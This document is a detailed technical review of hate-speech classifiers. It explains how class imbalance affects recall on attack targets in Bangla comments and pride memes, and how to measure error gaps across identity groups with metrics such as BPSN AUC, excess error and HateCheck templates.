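In the Bangla data, the classes rank in the same order by recall as by number of training comments: 21,190 for "none", 5,646 for individuals, 3,846 for organizations, 2,635 for communities and 2,205 for society. So the classifiers may do badly on communities only because they were trained on fewer examples.

Class imbalance can lower recall in two ways. A rare label gives the model fewer different wordings to learn from. Training also pushes the model's probabilities towards the proportions in the data, so the model tends to label a comment with few clues "none". For example, if it gives a comment a 35% chance of attacking a community and a 40% chance of attacking nobody, it labels the comment "none".

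In an extreme case, a model never predicts the rare labels. XLM-RoBERTa, one of the four models that Nabil and colleagues trained, had a recall of 0.5974 and a precision of 0.3568 on the target task, the same scores as a program that answers "none" to everything. The model can do the task, since Hoque and colleagues trained a version of it that reached 70.19%.

Recall also followed class size in older English results, though the models of 2019 are now only of historical interest. OLID, a tweet collection by Zampieri and colleagues, was used in the OffensEval 2019 competition. Its training set has 2,407 tweets that attack individuals, 1,074 that attack groups and 395 that attack something else. The best-known baseline, a small neural network, found 94% of the attacks on individuals, 60% of those on groups and none of the rest. The task included only tweets with a known target, so every error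 was a confusion between target types.

Individuals are the most common target in both datasets, so neither shows whether errors on the other targets come from rarity or difficulty. A fairer test needs data in which communities are the most common target, such as PrideMM, which the CASE 2025 meme competition used. *Multimodal Hate, Humor, and Stance Event Detection in Marginalized Sociopolitical Movements* (Thapa, Shah and colleagues) describes PrideMM as a collection of 5,063 images with text about the LGBTQ+ pride movement. Gurung and Shakya (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and text in a common form, and reported its results for each target in *Team MemeMasters@CASE 2025*.

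| Label | Training images | Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 931 | 117 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Undirected | 617 | 77 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Organization | 238 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Individual | 199 | 25 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Here the classifier found 69% of the attacks on communities and 44% of those on individuals, the reverse of the Bangla result. All the images in this task are hateful, so these figures are most comparable to the right-hand column of the earlier table on confusion, which shows 89% for individuals and 63% for communities.

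The 44% recall is based on 25 images, of which 11 were caught. The formula above is unreliable for so few images. The Wilson interval, a version for small samples, runs from 27% to 63%, compared with 60% to 77% for communities. The difference between the two recalls could be anything from about 4 to 44 points, so recall is probably higher for communities, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

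The model also overused the label "community", giving it to about 150 of the 249 test images when only 117 belonged in that class. The same bias towards the common class improves results for individuals in the Bangla data. A model that labelled every image "community" would have 100% recall on communities but could not tell targets apart.

So attacks on communities aren't always harder to recognize. But rarity doesn't seem to explain all the errors on memes either. "Undirected" has the worst recall despite having the second-largest number of training images. Its attacks on abstract topics and vague groups probably have little in common. "Organization" has a higher recall than "individual" with only slightly more training images, but the two classes have just 30 and 25 test images, so the difference could be due to chance.

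Each dataset's topic also matters. In a collection about the pride movement, most attacks on communities probably concern LGBTQ+ people, so a model can rely on a fairly small set of words and symbols. Comments on a Bangladeshi news channel attack many communities. If the vocabulary of abuse changes from group to group, as Waseem and colleagues argued, 2,635 of these comments may be less useful for training than 931 memes that are largely about one group.

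There is stronger evidence against the rarity explanation in the Bangla data itself. Hoque and colleagues trained another model to predict the type of hate in the same comments. These were its results:

| Type of hate | Training comments | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 8,212 | 51.7% |
| Political | 4,227 | 61.5% |
| Profane | 2,331 | 76.2% |
| Religious | 676 | 53.1% |
| Sexist | 122 | 55.2% |

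The largest class has the lowest recall. Profane comments are much rarer than abusive ones but contain swear words, which are easy to learn. "Abusive" covers insults of every sort, and the model labelled 682 of the 2,312 abusive comments "none". (The figure for sexism rests on 29 comments, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 72%.)

Recall is 23 points higher for hate aimed at individuals than for hate aimed at communities, and differences in profanity explain little of this gap. About 23% of the test comments against individuals are profane, compared with 17% of those against communities. If a classifier recognized each type of hate at the rates in the table regardless of target, this difference in mix would put recall for individuals only 1.4 points ahead.

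Rarity seems to be one cause of the low recall on communities, though probably not the only one. To measure how much it contributes, researchers could remove attacks on individuals from the Bangla training set until 2,635 remain, as many as for communities, and train the classifier again. If recall on individuals dropped to around 41%, rarity would explain the gap. If it stayed near 60%, attacks on communities in this dataset would be harder to identify for some other reason, such as their vocabulary or the quality of their labels.

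CrisisHateMM, a collection of memes about the war in Ukraine by Bhandari and colleagues, could also be used to test this. It has the same kinds of target as the pride memes, but communities are the rarest of its three specific targets. If rarity explains the errors, the same model trained separately on each collection should do much worse on communities in the war memes than in the pride memes. The collections also differ in topic, so this would be weaker evidence than the experiment with the Bangla comments.

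### What teams tried

Most teams in the Bangla competition tried to correct the imbalance, but this produced small gains at best, and few teams tested one change at a time.

Hasan and Mahim's winning system has two stages. The first separates "none" from everything else. The second chooses a target for the remaining comments and can return a comment to "none" if the first stage was wrong. Each stage combines seven BanglaBERT models trained on different parts of the data.

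The published precision and recall are enough to work out how many detections the system missed. It labelled 5,263 "none" comments correctly with a precision of 0.819 on that class, so it must have used the label about 6,426 times. The other 1,163 were missed detections, comments that did have a target. The remaining 704 errors on comments with a target were confusions between targets. Hoque and colleagues' one-stage system had 1,214 missed detections and 684 confusions, so the two systems made each kind of error about equally often.

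Hasan and Mahim give no results for a one-stage version of their system, so their win is weak evidence that two stages help. Fahim and Khan (2025), in *PerceptionLab at BLP-2025 Task 1*, compared one stage with two, but for classifying the type of hate, not its target. They tested three language models, each with and without extra training on social media comments, and the one-stage classifier scored higher in all six cases. With the best model it scored 72.65%, against 71.94% for two stages. However, the second stage of their two-stage system couldn't change a comment's label back to "none", so every false alarm in the first stage became a final error. Hasan and Mahim's design avoids that problem.

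A two-stage system can also lose much of a rare class in the first stage. In Hasan and Mahim's system for classifying types of hate, the first stage passed on only 11 of the 29 sexist comments, and the second stage labelled none of those 11 as sexist.

Developers can give rare classes more weight by repeating their examples during training (over-sampling) or multiplying their loss by a larger number (class weights). Hasan and Mahim tried both and found that neither fully overcame the bias towards common classes. Gurung and Shakya used over-sampling for the meme targets, but recall on individuals was still only 44%. Repeating 199 images doesn't add any new ways of attacking a person to the training data.

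In the same meme competition, Bhattarai, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Overfitters@CASE2025*, used class weights and came sixth in the target task, with an F1 of 0.563. They attribute this result partly to the weights but report no run without them. They ranked higher in this task than in the other three, which is consistent with their explanation.

Hoque and colleagues added comments from two public Bangla datasets to improve detection of sexist, religious and political hate. The model scored higher on the development data but did poorly on the test set, so they returned to the original training data. They suspect that the added comments were too different from the YouTube comments, or that the model overfit to them.

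Fahim and Khan used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 8,000 sexist comments for their training data and kept 6,810 after people had checked them. Their best model still found only 4 of the 29 sexist comments in the test set. Hoque and colleagues' model found 16, although its training data included only 122 sexist comments. Fahim and Khan note that the generated comments were mostly stereotypes and dismissive remarks, with few slurs or subtler insults, which evidently limited how much they helped.

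Rewording existing comments hasn't worked reliably either. Hasan and Mahim created new versions of comments by translating them into another language and back, but saw no improvement. Bahash-AI added 28,220 comments by translating the originals into English, paraphrasing them and translating the results back into Bangla. It came twentieth in the target task with 69.54%, slightly below the 70.25% that Hoque and colleagues got from plain BanglaBERT. But Code_Gen, which came second, also used data augmentation, along with several other techniques, so the approach doesn't rule out a high ranking.

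**Joint training.** A model can learn the type, severity and target of hate together. It processes the comment once and has a separate output layer for each of the three questions, and training minimizes a weighted sum of their losses:

Total loss = α × loss for type + β × loss for severity + γ × loss for target

A joint model predicts a comment's type and target together, because each can help predict the other. Political hate often attacks an organization, for example, while most profane comments attack a person. Saha and colleagues give an example where this seems to have worked. A commenter couldn't imagine why anyone would vote for the Awami League, a Bangladeshi party. The separate target classifier mislabelled the target, but the joint model correctly labelled it "organization". Joint training did harm in another example, an insult to a man called Mosaddek. The separate models correctly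 labelled it as profane and aimed at an individual, while the joint model got the target right but mislabelled the type as "abusive".

Two examples are too few to show which effect is more common, and the scores don't show it either. The organizers ranked the joint task by the average over all three questions, so its scores aren't comparable with those for targets alone. Hasan and Mahim also won the joint task, with 73.92%, by combining the answers of separately trained systems. CUET-NLP_Zenith trained one model for all three questions and came second with 73.78%, although it had finished thirteenth in the target task. Joint training can therefore compete with separate training, but there is no sign that it solves the problem of rare targets.

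**Large language models.** Hasan and colleagues also tested two small LLMs on the target task, with the following results:

| Model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 34.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) | 43.4% | 59.8% |
| BanglaBERT | – | 71.5% |
| Always "none" | 59.7% | – |

Without training, both LLMs scored far below a program that always answers "none". But that program finds no attacks, so scoring below it doesn't make a model less useful. Llama's 34.0% accuracy amounts to 3,468 correct answers. Even if all of those were for "none" comments, the model would have got the other 2,625 of the 6,093 "none" comments (43%) wrong, either by naming a target where there was none or by giving no usable answer. The figure for Hoque and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier was 13%.

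After fine-tuning, Qwen3 scored within a tenth of a point of the program that always answers "none", so it may have learned little more than to give the most common answer. The team Ecstasy did much better with a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it using prompts that listed typical keywords for each type of hate, and came fourth in the target task with 73.17%.

These LLMs are small and date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. In 2025, a stronger model already did better at identifying the type of hate. Fahim and Khan got 59.8% from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without examples and 67.6% with 36 examples in the prompt, but they did not break down either score by target. Always answering "none" gives 56.4% on that task.

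Prompted models can lean towards "none" as well. In *PromptGuard at BLP-2025 Task 1*, Hossan and Roy Dipta (2025) gave an LLM examples of all six types in each prompt, asked it several times with different examples and took the majority answer. The model scored 67.6% on the type of hate, chose "none" too often and did worst on abusive comments. They point out that many words typical of abusive comments, such as the words for "lie", "shoe" and "shame", also occur in harmless ones. The model had not trained on the dataset's 19,954 harmless comments, which outnumber all the others, so that imbalance can't have caused its errors.

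## How to compare errors across identity groups

In BanglaMultiHate, the label "community" covers ethnic, religious and gender groups. A recall of 41% on communities could come from 41% on every group, or from 60% on some and 20% on others. Only a breakdown by identity group can show which.

Hate against one group can also look very different from hate against another. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) used four English datasets to build a separate collection for each of ten groups, including women, Jews and Black people. They trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on all ten. F1 was often above 0.70 on the group a classifier was trained on and below 0.40 on other groups. Classifiers trained on hate based on race or religion did especially badly on hate based on gender or sexuality.

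Real classifiers usually train on examples targeting many groups, so they shouldn't fail this badly. But a classifier trained on thousands of examples of racism may still learn little about sexism. The performance of prompted LLMs also varies by group. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) told eight models to adopt various political personas and detect hate speech. The results depended less on the persona than on the model's size or the group targeted.

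### Why raw error rates can mislead

A classifier can have different error rates for two groups even if it treats them identically. Suppose it misses 10% of openly hateful posts and 50% of posts that only hint at their meaning, whoever they attack.

| Group attacked | Open hate | Hinted hate | Missed | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 80 | 20 | 18 | 18% |
| Disabled people | 40 | 60 | 34 | 34% |

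The 16-point gap comes entirely from the mix of posts. It still matters to disabled people, who see more abuse stay online. But the developer should improve detection of implicit hate in general, and adding openly hateful posts about disabled people to the training data would probably help little.

The share of harmful texts also varies between groups. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) presents a public dataset of 1.8 million news comments labelled for toxicity, which includes rudeness as well as hate. For 450,000 of them, raters also recorded which identities the comment mentions. About 28% of the comments that mention gay people are toxic, compared with 14% of those that mention women and 8% of all comments.

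Precision and F1 are hard to compare across groups when the share of toxic comments differs between them. If a classifier finds 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of non-toxic ones in both groups, its precision is 86% for comments about gay people and 72% for comments about women, because a larger share of the comments about gay people is toxic. False-negative and false-positive rates don't have this problem because the first is calculated only from toxic comments and the second only from non-toxic ones.

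### Comparing false-negative and false-positive rates

The simplest method has four steps:

1. For each hateful post, record which group it attacks. For each harmless post, record which groups it mentions.
2. Run the classifier with the threshold that the platform actually uses.
3. For each group, calculate the false-negative rate on the hateful posts that attack it and the false-positive rate on the harmless posts that mention it.
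4. Calculate a confidence interval for each rate, and compare the groups.

The first step, finding the comments that mention each group, takes the most work. A keyword search is easy, but a search for "gay" would miss a comment about "same-sex marriage", so Borkan and colleagues used human raters.

Calculating a classifier's error rates for an identity group requires counts of both its correct and incorrect decisions. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that Perspective API correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". Its precision was therefore 15%. The false-positive rate can't be calculated from these two counts because it also depends on how many harmless texts the service left unflagged.

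Some researchers combine the gaps into a single number. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, use the false positive equality difference:

FPED = Σᵢ |FPR − FPRᵢ|

Here FPR is the overall false-positive rate and FPRᵢ is the rate for identity term *i*. A matching measure, FNED, uses false-negative rates. Since both are sums, they tend to grow as researchers add identity terms, and neither shows which group is worse off.

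Analysts can check whether a gap in error rates comes from the mix of posts by comparing groups within each kind of post, such as open and hinted hate. In the invented example, the gap disappears when they do this. But the method only accounts for differences between posts that someone has labeled.

### How many posts a comparison needs

Error rates are very uncertain for identity groups with few example posts. If a classifier misses 6 of 20 hateful posts about disabled people, its false-negative rate is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from 15% to 52%. If it misses 150 of 500, the rate is still 30%, but the interval runs from 26% to 34%.

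Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, gives a cautious formula for the number of examples needed to establish a gap with 95% confidence:

n > [2σ² + 2δ/(3γ)] × ln(40) / δ²

The observed gap is δ, the smaller group's share of the examples is γ, and σ² is the variance in individual examples' contributions to the gap. For a five-point gap between two equally large groups, Ethayarajh calculates that 11,903 examples are needed. This figure assumes the largest possible variance (σ² = 4), which would occur only if the classifier got practically everything wrong.

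With error rates of 25% and 20%, σ² is about 0.9 and the same formula gives roughly 2,750 examples. If the group with the higher rate supplies only 5% of the examples, the number rises to about 16,350. When the comparison is of false negatives, all of these examples have to be hateful posts. Many published test sets are far smaller, so a finding of "no significant difference" for a small group often means only that there wasn't enough data.

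Comparing many groups increases the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist. If a classifier treated seven groups equally and the seven comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one 95% interval would indicate a difference would still be about 30% (1 − 0.95⁷). Researchers should therefore be wary of a single modest gap that they didn't predict.

### Subgroup AUC, BPSN and BNSP

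Error rates depend on the threshold. Borkan and colleagues proposed three measures that use the classifier's scores directly. All are versions of AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

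AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

A perfect ordering gives 1 and random scores give about 0.5. To compute the three measures for a group, the analyst separates the posts that mention the group from all the others, which form the background. Each measure then compares a different pair of sets:

| Measure | Harmless posts | Hateful posts | What a low value suggests |
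|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | about the group | about the group | The classifier can't separate hate from harmless talk about the group |
| Background-positive subgroup-negative (BPSN) AUC | about the group | background | Harmless posts about the group score too high, so false positives are likely |
| Background-negative subgroup-positive (BNSP) AUC | background | about the group | Hateful posts about the group score too low, so false negatives are likely |

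Suppose a classifier gives eight posts these scores:

| | Harmless | Hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about Muslims | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.70, 0.90 |
| Background posts | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.80 |

- **Subgroup AUC:** 0.70 and 0.90 are both higher than 0.40 and 0.60, so all four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 1.
- **BPSN AUC:** the background post at 0.50 is hateful but scores below the harmless post about Muslims at 0.60. The other three pairs are correct, so the AUC is 0.75.
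- **BNSP AUC:** 0.70 and 0.90 are both higher than 0.10 and 0.20, so the AUC is 1.

The classifier separates hateful posts about Muslims from harmless ones, but it scores the harmless ones too high compared with posts on other subjects. The AUC for all eight posts together, 15/16 or 0.94, would not reveal this error.

An early version of Perspective had the same problem. Borkan and colleagues tested it on 77,000 simple artificial sentences, half of them toxic. For sentences containing "homosexual", subgroup AUC was 0.98 but BPSN AUC was only 0.43, so a harmless sentence with that word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. A later version, trained on additional harmless examples, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91. It also did better on short real comments, but improved much less across comments of all lengths.

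Scores can also shift without changing the order of hateful and harmless posts. Borkan and colleagues measure this with two average equality gaps, one for hateful posts and one for harmless posts. Each gap is 0.5 minus the probability that a post about the group scores lower than a background post with the same label. Zero means no overall shift, and the maximum is 0.5. In the example with eight posts, the gap is 0.25 for hateful posts and 0.5 for harmless ones, because both harmless posts about Muslims score higher than both harmless background posts.

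*HateXplain* (2020) computes the three AUCs for ten communities and combines each of them across the communities with a power mean:

M = [(m₁ᵖ + … + m_Nᵖ) / N]^(1/p)

With a negative *p*, low values count more. If nine groups have an AUC of 0.9 and one has 0.5, the ordinary mean is 0.86, but the power mean with *p* = −5 is 0.73. A bad result on one group therefore lowers the power mean more than the ordinary mean, though readers still need the separate values to identify the group.

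### What AUC hides

AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a platform has to choose one. With a threshold of 0.45, the classifier in the example catches all four hateful posts but flags one of the two harmless posts about Muslims. With 0.65, it flags nothing harmless but misses one of the two hateful background posts. The choice of threshold changes who is harmed by the errors, but all three AUCs stay the same.

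The AUCs don't depend on how many harmful and harmless texts each group has, but they do depend on how those texts are worded. If abuse of disabled people relies more on hints than abuse of Muslims does, the subgroup AUC for disabled people will probably be lower even if the classifier treats both groups alike. AUC also requires scores, so researchers can't calculate a useful AUC for a prompted LLM that returns only "hateful" or "not hateful".

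Outside auditors also have to pay for queries. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a biased hate speech classifier whose AUC differed by about 0.14 between dominant and marginalized groups, then tried to estimate this gap from the outside. When they sampled evenly from the groups and labels, they needed an average of 5,956 queries to reach an error of 0.02 and 452 to reach 0.05.

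Their own method needed only 144 and 80 queries. It repeatedly trains two imitation models that both match the scores collected so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and one with the smallest. It then requests scores for the comments on which the two models disagree most. This greatly reduces the number of queries, but the auditors still need a large collection of comments labeled for toxicity and identity.

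### Template tests and HateCheck

A template test repeats one sentence with only the identity term changed, which removes other differences in wording. If a classifier flags "I hate immigrants" but not "I hate women", the identity term must have caused the difference.

Röttger and colleagues' *HateCheck* uses templates to test 29 specific abilities. The researchers drew 59 candidate tests from earlier studies and interviews with 21 people at 16 British, German and American organizations that deal with online hate. They kept those for which they could write short English texts with clear labels, and left out humour, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

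There are 18 tests of hateful texts and 11 of harmless texts that resemble hate, in 11 classes:

| Class | Hateful tests | Harmless tests | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derogation | 4 | 0 | 560 | "Immigrants are a pest." |
| Threats | 2 | 0 | 273 | A threat to shoot the next member of a group |
| Slurs | 1 | 2 | 255 | Harmless: "this queer feeling" |
| Profanity | 1 | 1 | 240 | Harmless: swearing about forgotten keys |
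| Pronouns | 2 | 0 | 273 | Hate that refers back to a group as "them" |
| Negation | 1 | 1 | 273 | Harmless: "No Muslim deserves to die." |
| Phrasing | 2 | 0 | 273 | Hate in the form of a question or an opinion |
| Harmless mentions of a group | 0 | 2 | 315 | "I love immigrants." |
| Counter speech | 0 | 2 | 314 | Quoting a hateful remark to condemn it |
| Abuse of unprotected targets | 0 | 3 | 192 | "You make me sick." |
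| Spelling variations | 5 | 0 | 760 | "I haet women." |

The researchers wrote 3,901 cases, most of them from 460 templates, and five annotators checked each one. Agreement was very high (Fleiss' kappa of 0.93). They dropped 22 cases on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with every case from the same templates. That left 3,728 cases, of which 2,563 are hateful. The seven groups are women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Each hateful case also has a label for whether it attacks individuals or a group in general.

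Three *HateCheck* tests cover abuse that isn't based on a protected characteristic, with 65 cases attacking objects such as cauliflower, 65 attacking individuals and 62 attacking groups such as artists or capitalists. *HateCheck* labels them all non-hateful, so flagging one as hateful is an error. Melis and colleagues found that, averaged over prompts with different definitions, Llama 3 got 62% of the cases about individuals wrong, Flan-T5 44% and Mistral 34%. A platform that wants to remove all personal abuse wouldn't count these as errors.

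The full suite has different numbers of cases for different groups. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) reports 178 harmless cases about gay people but only 106 about trans people. One reason is reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves without hate. Of the 81 such cases, 47 contain slurs for gay people. A classifier that flagged those 47 and no other harmless case about either group would have a false-positive rate of 26% for gay people and 0% for trans people. Those errors would harm gay users who reclaim these words, but the comparison wouldn't show that the classifier treats the same sentence differently depending on which group it mentions. To test that, analysts should use only the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups.

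### HateCheck's results from 2021

Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two Twitter datasets, one from Davidson and colleagues and the other known as Founta. They also tested Perspective and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool. These were the accuracies on the 421 shared templates:

| Group | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% | 23.0% |
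| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.8% | 26.4% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% | 25.9% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% | 26.6% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% | 23.0% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 27.6% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 25.9% |

The first BERT model got 65% of the sentences about women wrong, more than twice its error rate for any other group. The second did worst on sentences about disabled people. Both started from the same model, so the training data probably explains much of the difference.

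A classifier can have similar accuracy for every identity group and still perform poorly. In tests that are now dated, Perspective and SiftNinja each had similar accuracy across groups. Of the 421 templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are not, so a program that never flagged anything would score 22.8%. SiftNinja scored barely more than that, and it missed 91% of the hateful cases in the full suite. A program that flagged everything would score 77.2%, only slightly less than Perspective.

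### Excess error

Excess error is a group's error rate minus the average rate of the other groups on the same templates. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, who apply it to LLMs, calculate it as follows:

Excess error of group g = (1/T) × Σₜ [eₜ,g − (1/(G − 1)) × Σₕ≠g eₜ,ₕ]

T is the number of templates and G the number of groups. The value eₜ,g is 1 if the model gets template *t* wrong for group *g* and 0 if it gets it right. The steps are:

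1. Choose templates that exist for every group, and keep hateful and harmless ones separate.
2. For each template, record whether the model makes an error for group *g*.
3. Subtract the share of the other groups for which it makes an error on the same template.
4. Average these differences over all the templates.

Suppose a model misses the sentence about women in 3 of 10 hateful templates, a false-negative rate of 30%. Across the other six groups, it misses 3 of 60 sentences, or 5%. The excess false-negative rate for women is the difference, 25 percentage points.

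Researchers can calculate an interval with a bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample of templates from the original set, allowing repeats, and recomputing the excess error thousands of times. With only ten templates, about 2.8% of the samples (0.7¹⁰) would contain none of the three templates in which the model missed the sentence about women, and the excess would then be zero or negative. A 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% at each end, so it would include zero despite the gap of 25 points.

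The excess errors of all groups add up to zero. In this example, the other six groups average about −4 points because the model does badly on women. A negative value therefore doesn't mean the model favours a group. A program that missed all hate would have an excess error of zero for every group.

### What templates leave out

The results can depend heavily on how researchers word the templates. Seshadri and colleagues took five templates from an older toxicity test and wrote 43 variations similar in meaning, changing "is a" to "can be described as", for example. For a fine-tuned model, FPED fell from 7.69 to 5.78 and FNED rose from 1.22 to 2.77. The original five alone had made the model's false negative rates look much more even across groups. *HateCheck* has many more templates, which should make its averages less sensitive to any one wording.

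Templates also differ from natural posts. The *HateCheck* cases average about nine words and have no surrounding conversation, images or recent slang. Hartmann and colleagues consider such tests a poor match for real use. The *HateCheck* paper warns that a good result shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. The suite also has no cases about people who belong to two of the groups, such as Black women, and no tropes specific to one group.

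A template test has to leave out tropes about particular groups, because its sentences must be identical except for the group named. This is a serious limitation, since Yoder and colleagues found that much of the typical vocabulary of hate comes from stereotypes and histories specific to each group. The test can show that a model reacts differently to the word "women", but not how much real misogyny the model misses.

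The same sentence can mean different things depending on which group it names. In one *HateCheck* template, the speaker would rather die than date a member of the group. About Muslims, that sounds like bigotry, but about women it could also be an exaggerated statement of sexual orientation. If a model makes an error on that sentence only for women, the error may be partly due to the template.

Researchers have built similar tests for other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers Southeast Asian languages, including Tagalog and Thai. Other researchers use such tests to study scores as well as labels. In *What the #?*!*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2025) found that merely mentioning certain identities raised the hatefulness scores of several detectors.

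Template results are most convincing when natural posts show the same gap. If a model has a high excess error for women on templates and also misses more real abuse of women, the identity term is probably part of the cause. If only the real posts show a gap, analysts should look first at differences in wording and difficulty.

### How often studies check for bias

Most studies of hate speech detection don't fully report whether their classifiers work equally well for different identity groups. In Iftikhar and Ayyasamy's 2026 review, which judged 56 studies against ten quality criteria, 20 (35.7%) did, while 25 reported computational requirements. According to Vergani, studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report a fairness evaluation.

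## Which groups' abuse classifiers miss or over-flag

Most studies that compare identity groups find that classifiers score harmless posts as too abusive when the posts mention gay people or Muslims, and that classifiers miss far more hate when it is worded indirectly. Studies agree less about which groups classifiers miss the most abuse against, because the answer often changes with the model or dataset.

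### Harmless posts that mention a group

In the preprint *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) measured how far a group's name alone shifts a hatefulness score. They used 333 *HateCheck* templates that exist for all seven groups and contain no slurs. They subtracted the median score of each template's seven versions from each version's score, then averaged the results by group. A positive average means that naming the group raises scores.

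The five models tested were HateBERT, which is BERT with extra training on posts from banned Reddit communities; ToxDect, whose developers had tried to reduce bias; Perspective API's score for identity attacks; and two sizes of Llama Guard 3, Meta's LLM for classifying unsafe content. All five scored sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims too high, and sentences about women and disabled people too low. ToxDect had the largest shift, almost 34 points out of 100 for sentences about Black people.

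Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial services between March and August 2024: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation tool and Perspective API. In one experiment they replaced a word for a marginalized group with its dominant counterpart in about 35,000 sentences. These are the average scores of the five services for one harmless example:

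| Sentence | Score | Counterpart | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Being Muslim is fun" | 0.42 | "Being Christian is fun" | 0.36 |
| "Being Jewish is fun" | 0.40 | "Being Christian is fun" | 0.36 |
| "Being LGBTQIA+ is fun" | 0.31 | "Being Straight is fun" | 0.25 |
| "Being Black is fun" | 0.31 | "Being White is fun" | 0.33 |
| "Being Latinx is fun" | 0.24 | "Being White is fun" | 0.33 |
| "Being Female is fun" | 0.16 | "Being Male is fun" | 0.18 |

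Across all the sentences, words for LGBTQIA+ people raised every service's scores. The word "gay" raised them by 0.24 on average, and "LGBTQ+" by only 0.05.

The two studies' findings about Black people seem to differ because the studies made different comparisons. Jin and colleagues compared Black people with six other groups that often face abuse. The audit by Hartmann and colleagues compared "black" with "white" and found only a small increase, but "white" apparently raises scores too. So a sentence about Black people can score higher than one about immigrants but no higher than one about white people.

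The audit found extreme false positive rates for some groups. It included 400 statements about Jews, half of them harmless, from ToxiGen, a dataset of largely machine-written texts. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. It over-flagged the most of the five services, and also flagged 58% of harmless news comments on all subjects.

### Whose abuse goes undetected

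The groups whose names lower a score tend to be the ones whose abuse a classifier misses. Jin and colleagues checked this with GPT-HateCheck, a set of about 4,600 test sentences that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote to be more natural than templates. This was the models' recall on the hateful sentences:

| Group | HateBERT | ToxDect | Perspective | Llama Guard 3 (1B) | Llama Guard 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
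| Women | 59% | 25% | 62% | 79% | 83% |
| Trans people | 78% | 35% | 85% | 83% | 95% |
| Gay people | 87% | 81% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Black people | 86% | 96% | 97% | 94% | 98% |
| Disabled people | 61% | 23% | 55% | 76% | 93% |
| Muslims | 85% | 97% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Immigrants | 76% | 36% | 58% | 81% | 79% |

Subtracting each model's average shift for a group from its scores for that group raised Perspective's recall from 62% to 78% for women and from 55% to 75% for disabled people, while its precision for both groups stayed at 95% or more. For Black people, recall fell from 97% to 84%. Much of the hate against women that Perspective missed had evidently scored just below the threshold. The correction did little for ToxDect and Llama Guard, because almost all their scores are close to 0 or 1.

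The audit paints a different picture of women, who received some of the most accurate moderation. Hartmann and colleagues used pinned AUC, which is the AUC on a set of texts that are half about the group and half a random sample of the whole dataset. AUC ignores the platform's threshold, which probably explains part of the disagreement, but the datasets matter as well. These are some of the results for Amazon and OpenAI:

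| Service and dataset | Women | Black people | Disabled people | LGBTQIA+ people | Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Civil Comments | 95% | 86% | 96% | 85% | 89% |
| Amazon, HateXplain | 86% | 80% | – | 90% | 88% |
| Amazon, ToxiGen | 86% | 68% | 80% | 69% | 75% |
| OpenAI, Civil Comments | 79% | 73% | 83% | 72% | 74% |
| OpenAI, HateXplain | 86% | 88% | – | 95% | 93% |
| OpenAI, ToxiGen | 82% | 87% | 93% | 86% | 85% |

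Among the groups in the audit, OpenAI's tool performed worst on LGBTQIA+ people in Civil Comments, which contains news comments, but best on them in HateXplain, which contains social media posts. In ToxiGen, it performed worst on women. Testing it on only one of these datasets would have led to wrong conclusions about the other two.

The paper is inconsistent about which groups are worst off. According to its abstract, the services miss indirect abuse of LGBTQIA+ people in particular, but its discussion lists disabled, Asian and Latino people instead. OpenAI has replaced its moderation model since the audit.

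### Indirect wording

The wording of an attack often matters more than which group it is against. Hartmann and colleagues report these error rates for whole datasets:

| Service | False positives, Civil Comments | Misses, Civil Comments | False positives, ToxiGen | Misses, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
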